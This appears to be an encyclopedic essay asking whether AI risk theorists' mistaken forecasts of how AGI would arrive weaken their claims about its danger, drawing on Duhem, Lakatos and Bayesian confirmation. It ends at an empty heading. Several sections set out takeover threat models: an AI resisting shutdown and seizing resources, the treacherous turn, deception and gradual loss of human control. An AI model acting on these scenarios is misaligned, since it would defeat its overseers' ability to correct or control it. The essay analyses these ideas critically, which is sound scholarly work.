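# Whether misjudging the path to AGI should reduce trust in AI risk theorists' other claims

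## The expected route to AGI, the actual one and the claims in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Since the early 2000s, a small group of theorists has argued that AI far more capable than humans would, by default, have goals its makers did not intend and the power to pursue them disastrously. This claim, the core risk thesis, now has supporters well outside the original group. The theorists' expectations about how AGI would come about have fared badly. The best-known early scenarios did not describe today's AI, which large companies build by training enormous neural networks on human writing. Some critics conclude that people who misjudged the route deserve less trust about the danger. Defenders reply that the danger never depended on the route.

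### The theorists and what they expected

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did the most to develop the case. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts that the institute first meant to build safe advanced AI itself and only later turned to the dangers. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the arguments and brought them to a wide audience. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and deliberately leaves open how anyone would build one.

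Yudkowsky has left an unusually full record of his expectations. In late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a single AI could improve its own abilities so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, a transcript of a 2011 in-person debate and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky. In the posts, Yudkowsky estimated that the jump would take weeks or hours.

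The most quoted version of the scenario comes from the 2011 debate, although people often date it to 2008. Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a programming team much like the small AGI projects of the day has some new deep insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and spends a while in its basement building an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The improved AI is better at reprogramming, so it improves itself again, leading to what the mathematician I. J. Good had called an intelligence explosion. Later in the debate, Yudkowsky said the AI might then absorb much of the internet, work out how proteins fold, and email a DNA sequence to a company that would mail back the proteins, giving the AI a start on nanotechnology.

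Yudkowsky thought AGI needed few further insights, partly because the human genome is too small to hold a very complicated design for the brain. He guessed it would take about ten more on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality, thought a hundred improbable, and ruled out a thousand. He also did not expect the project to need much hardware. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a page-by-page scoring of the predictions in the book, cites his rough estimate from 2008 that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps even one from 1996. In the 2013 report he still expected AI to depend mostly on algorithms, though he did not rule out a large agency using huge amounts of hardware.

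Hanson thought the basement scenario had a small chance of coming true, and was glad that somebody was working on it. He thought a powerful mind needs a large stock of knowledge and routines much more than a clever design, just as New York owes its strength mostly to its people and businesses and little to its street layout. So he expected many projects to improve together, copying from one another. Hanson comes out ahead in the scoring on computing power and on how easily AI projects would share methods and components, and Yudkowsky comes out ahead elsewhere. Hanson saw promise in Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts, and he thought computer copies of human brains slightly more likely to arrive before AI than after it. Neither man described anything like the systems that followed.

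Bostrom committed to much less. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists the routes to superintelligence from the second chapter of his book: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and running the copy as software), improvements to biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations of people. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation, he wrote that nobody knew which path would get there first and that he had no strong opinion about how long it would take.

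Bostrom hoped for a mathematical approach that works from first principles, because it would force the programmers to understand their own creation. He thought it less desirable to borrow loosely from the brain or rely on brute computing power, because either approach could succeed while its builders understood rather little. Development since then looks like a mixture of those two. Bostrom did not foresee the specific method. His example of brute force was genetic algorithms, which breed programs by variation and selection, and the article does not mention training on human text. Still, the charge of having misjudged the route applies far more to Yudkowsky than to Bostrom, who considered several routes, including something close to the one taken.

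### How today's systems came about

The change came in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet did very well at recognizing images, largely because running it on graphics chips let its makers build a much bigger network. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers now build a leading AI system. They start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, mostly from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes an error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Much of the post-training that follows uses reinforcement learning,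 in which developers reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can check. Nobody programs the resulting skills by hand. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Over the past decade, most gains in capability came from larger models, more data and more computing power. Since the start of 2025, they have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a system compute for longer before it answers.

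Few organizations can afford this. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), a scientific panel of the United Nations counts 107 notable AI models from 2025, 59 of them from institutions in the United States and 35 from institutions in China. Private companies produced 91% of the total. The panel also reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. This long period of mass use doesn't fit the basement scenario, in which the world hardly notices AI until the final jump.

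The prediction that AI would advance suddenly is harder to judge than the others. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, Collier replies that AI has spent plenty of time in that range and that progress has followed fairly predictable trends. The UN panel cites one such trend: the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. That is very fast, but it is not a leap within a week. Such a leap could still happen, particularly since AI now does part of the work of AI research.

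### Two groups of claims

A route claim is a claim about who will build AGI, by what methods, with how much computing power and how suddenly. The table separates the theorists' route claims from their other claims.

| Group | Subject | Claim | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Architecture | People write the AI's code, and the AI then rewrites it | Developers train neural networks on data |
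| Route | Computing power | An ordinary desktop computer might be enough | Leading systems need tens of thousands of chips or more |
| Route | Project size | A small team with a few deep insights gets there | A handful of large firms lead |
| Route | Suddenness | The jump to vastly superhuman AI takes weeks or hours | Fast but gradual progress; a later jump remains possible |
| Other | Goals and intelligence | Any level of intelligence can go with any goal | A claim about what is possible, with no date to check |
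| Other | Power | Most goals give a capable AI reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown | Some laboratory tests bear on it; their meaning is in dispute |
| Other | Instilling goals | Developers cannot reliably give a superhuman AI the goals they intend | No superhuman AI exists to test it on |
| Other | Extinction | Extinction is very likely unless governments step in | Untested |

Even in the upper half, the failures are not all of the same kind. For all anyone knows, a desktop computer could run a human-level mind with the right program. But the expectation that AI would arrive that way, with hardware as a side issue, was wrong.

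Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He uses the thesis to argue against the idea that a more intelligent machine would naturally have better goals. The thesis establishes at most that a highly intelligent AI with terrible goals is possible, not how likely one is.

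The claim about power is called instrumental convergence. Burden traces it to Steve Omohundro, who proposed that a goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goal, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has a reason to stop its overseers from switching it off, since that would mean fewer paperclips, and a reason to turn the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory.

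None of this would matter much if the AI had the right goals, so much depends on how hard they are to instill. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) splits the difficulty into two tasks. Developers have to pick a goal that stays safe when a very capable AI pursues it to the limit, and they have to get that goal, or any goal they choose, into the system. MIRI considers the second task more fundamental. It compares training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste served them well until people invented junk food. In the same way, MIRI argues, training will leave an AI with rough stand-ins for the goals its developers intended, and the stand-ins will diverge from those goals as the AI grows more capable.

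As worded, these claims don't specify who builds the AI or on what machine. But the reasons for believing them may still depend on the route to AGI that was originally expected. Collier thinks MIRI's certainty of doom makes little sense without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments don't depend on one.

### Serious risk and near-certain doom

The claim in the last row of the table is much stronger than the core risk thesis, and many people who accept a version of the thesis reject that claim. MIRI's research leadership holds the extreme thesis, putting the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The moderate thesis, that the risk is serious enough to demand action, covers a wide range of opinion. Senior researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from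 AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton has spoken of a 10% chance within twenty years on one occasion and of more than 50% on another. The UN panel gives no such figure but warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. Collier, who is worried herself, writes that many researchers in the field see a real chance of AI taking over the world, but that most have important disagreements with MIRI.

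A simple calculation shows how far apart the two theses are. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, the world might ban the research, powerful AIs might have goals that lead them to leave humanity alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Disaster, which the paper defines as extinction, near-extinction or a loss of human autonomy, happens only if all four fail. Its probability is therefore the product of four failure rates, each estimated assuming the earlier safeguards have failed. Someone who gives every safeguard an even chance of working gets one in sixteen, or about 6%, which is alarming but much lower than MIRI's estimate.

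An estimate of 90% requires much more confidence. MIRI's figure already assumes that governments do not step in, which removes the ban from the list of safeguards. If the other three are equally likely to fail, each must have about a 96.5% chance of failing. MIRI does not derive its estimate this way, but anyone who holds it has to believe something similar. If a mistake about the route had inflated just one of those three probabilities, and the correct value was 70%, the overall estimate would drop to about 65%, which would rule out the extreme thesis but barely affect the moderate one.

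### How an error could spread

There are three ways in which a mistake about the route could count against the rest of what a theorist believes.

The prediction about the path to AGI and the claims about its danger may share a premise, in which case an error in it would undermine both. The obvious candidate is the premise that AI capabilities would jump suddenly. Removing it from the argument for danger would show how much of that argument still holds.

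Claims about the route to AGI and claims about its danger may share a method. Yudkowsky reached many of his conclusions about both by reasoning from general principles with little direct evidence. If that way of reasoning produced bad forecasts about hardware, it may also have produced bad ones about AI goals, even where the forecasts share no premises.

Another possibility is that the theorist is overconfident, which would be a reason to doubt his other confident predictions. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, makes this type of argument in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), using a list of Yudkowsky's past forecasts. He wants people to defer less to Yudkowsky's estimates of doom, where deferring means moving one's own belief towards someone else's because they hold it. He also writes that misaligned AI plausibly deserves more attention than any other existential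 risk. For him, then, the bad forecasts count against Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and the moderate thesis should be judged on its arguments.

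## How a failed prediction can leave a central hypothesis standing

People who accept the core risk thesis often say that the early theorists were right about the danger even though they were wrong about the route to AGI. Scientists have long defended theories in the same way, often responding to a failed prediction by keeping the theory and blaming some other assumption. Astronomers discovered at least one planet by reasoning this way, but they also searched for another that does not exist. Philosophers of science have spent more than a century trying to work out when this defence is reasonable.

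### Where the error lies

A theory rarely yields a prediction by itself. To predict where a planet will appear in a telescope tonight, an astronomer needs the law of gravity, but also the masses of the other planets, some optics, and the assumption that no unknown body is pulling on the planet. These additions to the law of gravity are called auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction turns out false, then the theory or at least one auxiliary assumption is false, but logic alone does not determine which.

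The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early 1900s that a failed prediction can leave a central hypothesis standing. One of his examples in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (Duhem, reprinted 1976) is Newton's hypothesis that light consists of tiny, very fast projectiles, which matter attracts or repels as they pass through it. Together with several other assumptions, this implies that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem thought this showed that Newton's system contained at least one error, but not that light doesn't consist of projectiles. The error might have been in the assumptions about the forces on them. Duhem believed that physicists could have built an optics of projectiles that agreed with Foucault's result, had they thought it worth the trouble. In 1905 Einstein did bring back particles of light,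 though they were very different from Newton's.

Duhem argued that physicists can only test a whole group of assumptions together, and he compared a physicist with a failing theory to a doctor. Unlike a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one by one, a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to guess the cause of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body.

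Anyone, whether an astrologer or an astronomer, can therefore keep a favourite theory forever without logical error by giving up one auxiliary assumption after another.

### Lakatos's rule and his test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when such a defence is good science. He was responding to Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories and give up the ones that fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought that history counted against naive versions of this view, which imply that a great many scientists were irrational to hold on to theories they should have recognized as refuted.

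Lakatos judged research programmes, which are series of theories that scientists develop over many years. A programme has a hard core, the few principles its members keep fixed. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core is a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number of planets and the way the atmosphere bends light. *Lakatos, Imre*, in the Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the core can't be compared with experiments without the belt. When a prediction fails, members of the programme should revise the belt rather than the core, a rule Lakatos called the negative heuristic. A programme also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for improving the belt whether or not a prediction has failed. Newton, for example, first worked out the motion of a single point-like planet around a fixed sun, which he knew to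 be unrealistic, and then added the complications in turn.

On its own, the rule would protect any dogma, so Lakatos added a test. A research programme is progressive if its revised versions predict new facts and observers then confirm some of them, and degenerating if its members only patch the theory after a prediction fails.

Parts of AI risk theory are closer to philosophy or mathematics than to astronomy, and may not predict observations at all. Lakatos gave a version of the test for such work in a 1968 essay, which Hartmann (2024) quotes in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*. He asked whether people are still solving the problem they started with, or a more interesting one, or are now working only on puzzles of their own making. Lakatos applied this test to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a logic of evidence. Carnap began by asking how strongly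 it is rational to believe a scientific theory, then retreated to belief in particular sentences, and finally to whether a person's beliefs are consistent with one another. Lakatos considered this degeneration.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Uranus, the outermost of the seven planets known in 1800, did not move quite as Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France, working independently, kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that there was nothing beyond Uranus. Each calculated the orbit an eighth planet would need to explain the irregularities. This was a bold revision because, as Strevens (2012) points out in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, nobody would have bet beforehand on a planet in that particular orbit. Once the calculations were done, the astronomer John Herschel considered the planet's existence proved "with a certainty hardly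 inferior to that of ocular demonstration". In September 1846, observers in Berlin looked close to the place Le Verrier had given them and found Neptune on the first night.

Thirteen years later, Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit. The pull of the known planets explains most of the shift but leaves about 43 seconds of arc per century unexplained, a little over a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier again kept Newton's laws and suggested that an undiscovered planet or group of small bodies lay between Mercury and the Sun. An amateur astronomer said he had seen such a planet cross the Sun's face, and astronomers named it Vulcan. They searched for it for decades, including during total eclipses, but none of the reported sightings held up. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity, his new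 theory of gravity, accounts for the missing 43 seconds without an extra planet, so this time the error was in the core hypothesis, Newton's laws.

Le Verrier defended Newton's theory in both cases by proposing an unseen planet, first Neptune and then Vulcan. It is hard to see what he did wrong the second time. The Vulcan hypothesis made a new prediction that a telescope could check, and Neptune was an excellent precedent. It met Lakatos's standards for a good revision until people looked for the planet and found nothing. Lakatos's test is therefore of little use for judging a revision when it is first proposed.

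Some revisions do look bad from the start. Strevens cites *Worlds in Collision*, a book in which the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky explained biblical miracles as the effects of giant comets passing close to the Earth. Such comets would have caused upheavals all over the planet, yet only a few scattered stories survive. Velikovsky answered that the events were so terrible that humanity had repressed the memory. This revision mainly explains why there is so little to find, whereas the discovery of Neptune gave astronomers a planet to study.

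Other cases are still unresolved. The motions of galaxies fit current gravitational theory only if galaxies contain large amounts of unseen matter, which Strevens puts at about 90% of a typical galaxy's mass. Most physicists accept that this dark matter exists, while a minority would rather revise the theory of gravity.

### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Lakatos was vague about how much confidence in a theory should survive a failed prediction. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, can calculate it. They multiply each hypothesis's prior (its probability before the evidence arrives) by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true), then rescale the results to add up to one. The philosopher Jon Dorling applied this method to a nineteenth-century puzzle about the Moon, first in 1979 and again in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian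 Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982).

Astronomers had noticed that the Moon was very gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained the effect, and his colleagues saw this as a triumph. Later Adams, one of the two men who had predicted Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected calculation no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment, so Newton's theory lost less credit than it had gained. Instead of the theory, they gave up the auxiliary assumption that nothing disturbs the Earth's rotation enough to matter. If tidal friction gradually slows the Earth's rotation, the days become longer, and the Moon seems to speed up when its motion is measured in days.

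Dorling gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption, that such disturbances are negligible, a prior of 0.6. He treats the two as independent, so the prior of each combination is the product of the individual probabilities. He then estimates how probable the observed acceleration is under each combination.

If the theory and the auxiliary are both true, the acceleration is impossible, and its likelihood is 0. If the auxiliary is false, some poorly understood influence is at work, and Dorling puts the chance that it produces an effect of the right sign and size at 1/20, whether or not Newton was right. If Newton was wrong but the auxiliary is true, the disturbances are negligible, so a rival theory of gravity has to explain the acceleration. Most serious rivals could not explain it either. Dorling guesses that, of the belief scientists gave to rival theories, only 1/50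 would have gone to those that yield this kind of effect, and that those theories would have had a 1/20 chance of getting the size right. The likelihood is therefore 1/50 times 1/20, or 1/1000.

| Newton's theory | Disturbances negligible | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
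| False | True | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 1/1000 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The products add up to 0.02006, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. After the observation, Newton's theory can be true only in the second row, so its probability is 0.897, almost unchanged. The auxiliary can be true only in the third row, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

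It is natural to suppose that the theory came off so well because astronomers trusted it more to begin with. Dorling had thought this was important himself, until he looked at the calculation more closely. The factor of 1/20 appears in every product that isn't zero, so it cancels, and what remains is a short formula:

new odds of the theory = old odds of the theory ÷ (1 + r × odds of the auxiliary)

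Here the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and r is the share of belief in rival theories that goes to those that can explain the observation. In the Moon case, r is 1/50 and the odds of the auxiliary are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so the theory's odds fall from 9 to 9 ÷ 1.03, or about 8.7. The next table gives the results for other numbers. The first three rows are Dorling's, and the rest apply his formulas to further cases.

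| Prior of theory | Prior of auxiliary | r | Theory afterwards | Auxiliary afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/50 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/50 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1/50 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1/50 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

Swapping the two priors, as in the second row, barely changes the result. The auxiliary still loses far more probability than the theory, even though it starts out much more probable. When r is this small, the theory loses more than the auxiliary only if the auxiliary is almost certain to begin with, as in the fourth row. But if the rivals can all explain the observation, so that r is 1, the hypothesis with the lower prior loses more. In the last row, that is the theory, which falls from 0.6 to 0.13.

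Dorling concluded that when a group of hypotheses fails a test, how much credibility each one loses depends more on how well its alternatives explain the result than on how probable it was beforehand. He thought this often protects theories in physics but seldom protects those in the social sciences, where plausible rivals are easy to find. For example, Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories implied they would, and blaming an auxiliary assumption could not save Marx from a serious loss of credibility.

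A failed prediction can even raise the probability of a theory. Einstein and Wander de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The effect they were looking for appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still counted the experiment in favour of the idea, because without such currents there was hardly any reason to expect such an effect. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy.

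### Where the probabilities come from

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo criticizes the Moon calculation in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996), describing it as a homework problem in which the student knows what the scientists concluded and has to find probabilities that lead there. The same arithmetic can be used to blame Newton's theory if the theory and the auxiliary exchange both their priors and their likelihoods. Exchanging only the priors is not enough, as the second row of the table shows. To answer Duhem's question this way, we still have to know whether the probabilities are right.

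Dorling has a partial answer. He chose his numbers to describe what astronomers of the time believed, and his conclusion holds for any prior for the auxiliary from a little below one half to about 0.99. But it depends heavily on the figure of 1/50, his own estimate of how they would have bet. And even if he described their beliefs correctly, that would not show they were justified, which is what Mayo wants to know. She also objects to the prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory, because it leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody had thought of yet, such as general relativity.

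Mayo also draws a distinction that matters for AI risk, between having evidence that an auxiliary assumption is false and merely lacking good evidence that it is true. Lacking good evidence is a reason not to blame the theory yet, but it is no reason to blame the auxiliary. She thinks the Moon's acceleration by itself left astronomers only without good evidence for the auxiliary, whereas a probability of 0.003 would mean they had evidence against it. For that, they needed separate evidence that tidal friction was slowing the Earth. Hartmann, a Bayesian, suspects that Lakatos would not have been impressed by Dorling's solution either, although two of Lakatos's own students helped to popularize it.

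Michael Strevens tried to get by with fewer made-up numbers. He considers cases in which an observation affects the theory only by showing that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true. If h is the prior of the theory and a is the probability of the auxiliary given that the theory is true, then in Strevens's formula the theory's new probability is

h × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a × h)

The result is always lower than h, unless the theory was already certain. The fall is small when the theory was very probable and the auxiliary was not, which agrees with the common-sense advice to suspect the weaker assumption. This fits the discovery of Neptune, since astronomers in the 1840s were nearly certain of Newton's laws and much less certain that they had found all the planets. It also fits Velikovsky's theory of colliding worlds, which most people found far less plausible than the assumption that humanity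 would not have forgotten such collisions.

For the Moon, however, the formula gives 0.78 for Newton's theory and 0.13 for the auxiliary, whereas Dorling got 0.90 and 0.003. The formula's figures match the fifth row of the table, where Newton's rivals explain the observation perfectly well. Strevens's assumption leaves out the fact that they mostly could not, and Dorling's result depended mostly on that. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman argued in 2005 that the assumption is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem, and the Moon seems to be an example. Strevens uses the formula only where the assumption is at least roughly right. He admits that deciding where it is can look like solving Duhem's problem in advance, and refers doubters to a more careful treatment.

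A neutral observer can't use either calculation to decide what to believe about a disputed theory, but both can help identify what a dispute is about. Two people who disagree about whether a failed prediction damages a theory may agree on the theory's prior probability but disagree about how well its rivals would have predicted the outcome.

### Lakatos sets no deadline

In an essay published in 1970, Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standards for judging research programmes have practical force only if they come with a time limit. A programme that has gone twenty years without a new success may be finished or may be about to recover. If it is reasonable to wait a little longer, it is hard to say why waiting longer still would be unreasonable.

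Lakatos told a story about an imaginary astronomer to show how long a theory can be defended. When a planet strays from its predicted path, the astronomer proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. When a larger telescope fails to find the unseen planet, the astronomer proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer proposes that a magnetic field upset the satellite's instruments. The astronomer is never forced to admit that the theory of gravity is wrong. Mayo notes that Lakatos went further and conceded that any hard core can be defended in this way "progressively".

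Lakatos answered Feyerabend by giving up the idea of a deadline for abandoning a research programme. He said scientists may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, so long as they don't deny its poor record. He was also happy for journals to reject the programme's papers and for foundations to refuse it money because of that record. Feyerabend replied that a standard hardly counts as one if it allows a scientist to do anything.

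This seems right as an objection to Lakatos's theory of rationality. More than half a century passed between Le Verrier's report on Mercury and Einstein's explanation, and no year in between stands out as the one in which astronomers should have stopped believing Newton's theory. The objection matters less to someone outside a programme who has to decide how far to trust it. That person only needs to know how the programme has done so far and whether its members describe the record honestly, not when they should give up on it.

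### What a defender of the core risk thesis has to show

One defence is that the predicted route to AGI was only an auxiliary assumption. In Lakatos's terms, this places the core risk thesis in the hard core, and the expectation that AGI would be a hand-written program built in a basement on a desktop computer in the protective belt. Whether that expectation belongs there depends on how the original arguments used it. Even if it does, the defence must still meet other conditions.

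In one respect, AI risk theorists are better off than Duhem's physicist, because parts of their theory can be examined separately, like the wheels of a watch. For example, we can see from existing data centres that leading AI systems need tens of thousands of chips, without having to infer it from a failed forecast. Such observations provide positive evidence, of the kind Mayo asks for, that several of the claims about the route to AGI were wrong as forecasts.

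Giving up an auxiliary assumption can still weaken the case for the core theory. Strevens explains that a theory and its auxiliary assumptions seldom remain independent, even if they started out that way, because scientists have usually relied on the auxiliaries in earlier tests of the theory. If an auxiliary turns out to be false, those tests lose their value, and the theory has less support than it seemed to have. The same applies to arguments about AI risk. Someone who feared AI because a small team might produce a superintelligence within days, before anybody could react, loses much of that reason if AI does not develop this way, but the worry that nobody knows how to give a machine the intended goals may be unaffected. A defender of the core risk thesis therefore has to show that enough of the reasons for it still hold without the false assumptions about the route to AGI.

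In Dorling's calculation, a route error counts heavily against the core only if people who rejected the core would have expected the actual route. Hanson, who doubted the basement scenario, was closer than Yudkowsky on computing power, but he did not foresee today's systems either. If the sceptics were about as surprised as the believers, r is small, and the surprise by itself is weak evidence about whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

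Even if the core has independent support, Lakatos's test requires defenders to replace the old assumptions with new ones about trained neural networks, and to use the revised theory to predict something its critics would not expect. They must make the prediction before the evidence comes in, and it must turn out true. The claim that a more powerful AI may yet become dangerous does not qualify, because it fits everything that has happened so far and would have fitted most other outcomes. A prediction about how present systems behave under particular conditions could pass the test if people who think AI will stay under control would have predicted something else.

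## Whether the argument for AI risk depended on the expected route

The expected route was only an auxiliary assumption if the theorists' original argument for the danger works without it. That argument made two claims about the route. The first was that people would write an AI's goals by hand. Defenders of the argument have since replaced this claim with another. The second was that AI would go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman too quickly for people to learn and correct course. Without this sudden takeoff, there is still a good argument that the risk is serious, but near-certain doom is much harder to defend.

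### The classic argument, premise by premise

Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, summarizes in one paragraph the classic argument, which he describes as the main thesis Yudkowsky and Bostrom advanced when they founded the field. The table divides the argument into steps, including those Ngo assumes without stating.

| Step | Premise | Route claim it uses |
|---|---|---|
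| 1 | People will eventually build AI far more intelligent than themselves | None |
| 2 | Such an AI will act like an idealized agent, a theoretical decision-maker with consistent preferences that always picks the option with the highest expected utility | None |
| 3 | Its makers cannot write down a goal that captures what people value | Architecture: people write the goal by hand |
| 4 | Pursuing almost any other goal to the limit gives the AI a reason to seize control, and leaves little that people value | None |
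| 5 | The AI will be able to seize control | Sudden takeoff: no rival is close behind |
| 6 | People will have no chance to notice the wrong goal and correct it | Sudden takeoff: there is no time to learn |

Step 2 has drawn heavy criticism, but the critics object to reasoning from idealized agents, and their objection would apply whatever the route.

Step 3 assumes that somebody writes the goal down, but nobody writes down the goals of a trained neural network. Defenders now use a different premise, that developers don't know how to get a chosen goal into an AI. Ngo lists this as a separate argument. Yudkowsky described the change in a conversation that Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). The old worry was that developers would narrowly miss the intended goal, for example by building an AI that cares about love and happiness but not about music and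 freedom. Yudkowsky now considers the technology too crude to get that close. He expects a network to learn rough versions of some of the intended values during training, then pursue them in new circumstances to a result nobody wanted.

Collier and Harms disagree about what the old argument was. According to Collier, Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically while it was improving itself. Harms recalls the argument being that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand, or how to specify a process that would arrive at them. If Collier is right, step 3 once depended on sudden takeoff as well. The newer version doesn't, but it needs its own evidence about how training goes wrong.

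The route matters most in steps 5 and 6, but even these require only that the AI become more intelligent quickly. In Ngo's paragraph, the AI could do this either by improving itself or by running on more hardware, so the argument does not require a small team, a basement or a desktop computer.

### What remained when people dropped the jump

Adamczewski (2019), who was then working at the Future of Humanity Institute, examined how the argument for AI risk changed as people became less sure of a sharp jump in AI capabilities. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, he describes the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as combining three features: the difficulty of alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) as the source of the risk, a sharp jump in capabilities, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely.

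In Adamczewski's analysis, the book's argument depends on the jump in three places. The first is the claim that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to take over the world. An AI whose rivals are almost as capable would have to defeat them too, and it is hard to see how one system could pull so far ahead without a jump. The second is the claim that people can't solve alignment by trial and error. The third is what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. According to a reader's summary posted under Adamczewski's piece, if capabilities grow gradually, there should first be AIs that have the wrong goals but are too clumsy to hide them, or that try to deceive people and get caught.

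Adamczewski names Paul Christiano and Katja Grace among the researchers who dropped the jump from the argument but kept alignment as the source of the danger. In their scenarios, companies deploy AI widely before anyone has solved alignment, and human values gradually stop shaping the future. Adamczewski points out that this changes which gap in ability matters. A decisive strategic advantage requires a gap between the leading AI and the next best one, but in the gradual scenario it is enough that AIs in general are more capable than people.

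Ngo gives a fuller version of Christiano's argument. In his version, soon after AIs reach human level, they earn most of the money in the economy and run its most important companies. Firms and countries that slow down to align their systems more carefully lose out to those that don't. As AIs become more intelligent, people can no longer follow their decisions well enough to give useful feedback, and eventually nobody can correct the differences between the AIs' values and human values. This is close to the core risk thesis, but it relies on competition instead of the jump.

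The reader who wrote the summary is not satisfied by the objection that people would have years to fix the problem while AI was still weak. A fault may be easy to see but hard to repair, and a slightly misaligned AI may be useful enough that its owners keep running it. Another reader was fairly confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but less confident about anything faster. In that reader's scenario, AI accidents get worse over years or decades while countries argue about what to do. Some ban the research and others speed it up, hoping that smarter systems will help with alignment, until an accident kills everyone.

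Gradual progress doesn't remove the danger, but it does weaken the argument. Adamczewski notes that supporters have generally worked out the newer arguments in less detail than the old one, and that Christiano and Grace do not seem to have a view on whether the harm they describe would be existential. He also discusses three dangers that don't come from misaligned AI. People might misuse AI, it might make war between great powers more likely, and competition might erode what people value. None of these depends much on a jump, but in his judgement they are rarely existential in scale. They also don't support the core risk thesis, which is about AI with goals its makers didn't intend.

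### New reasons for an old conclusion

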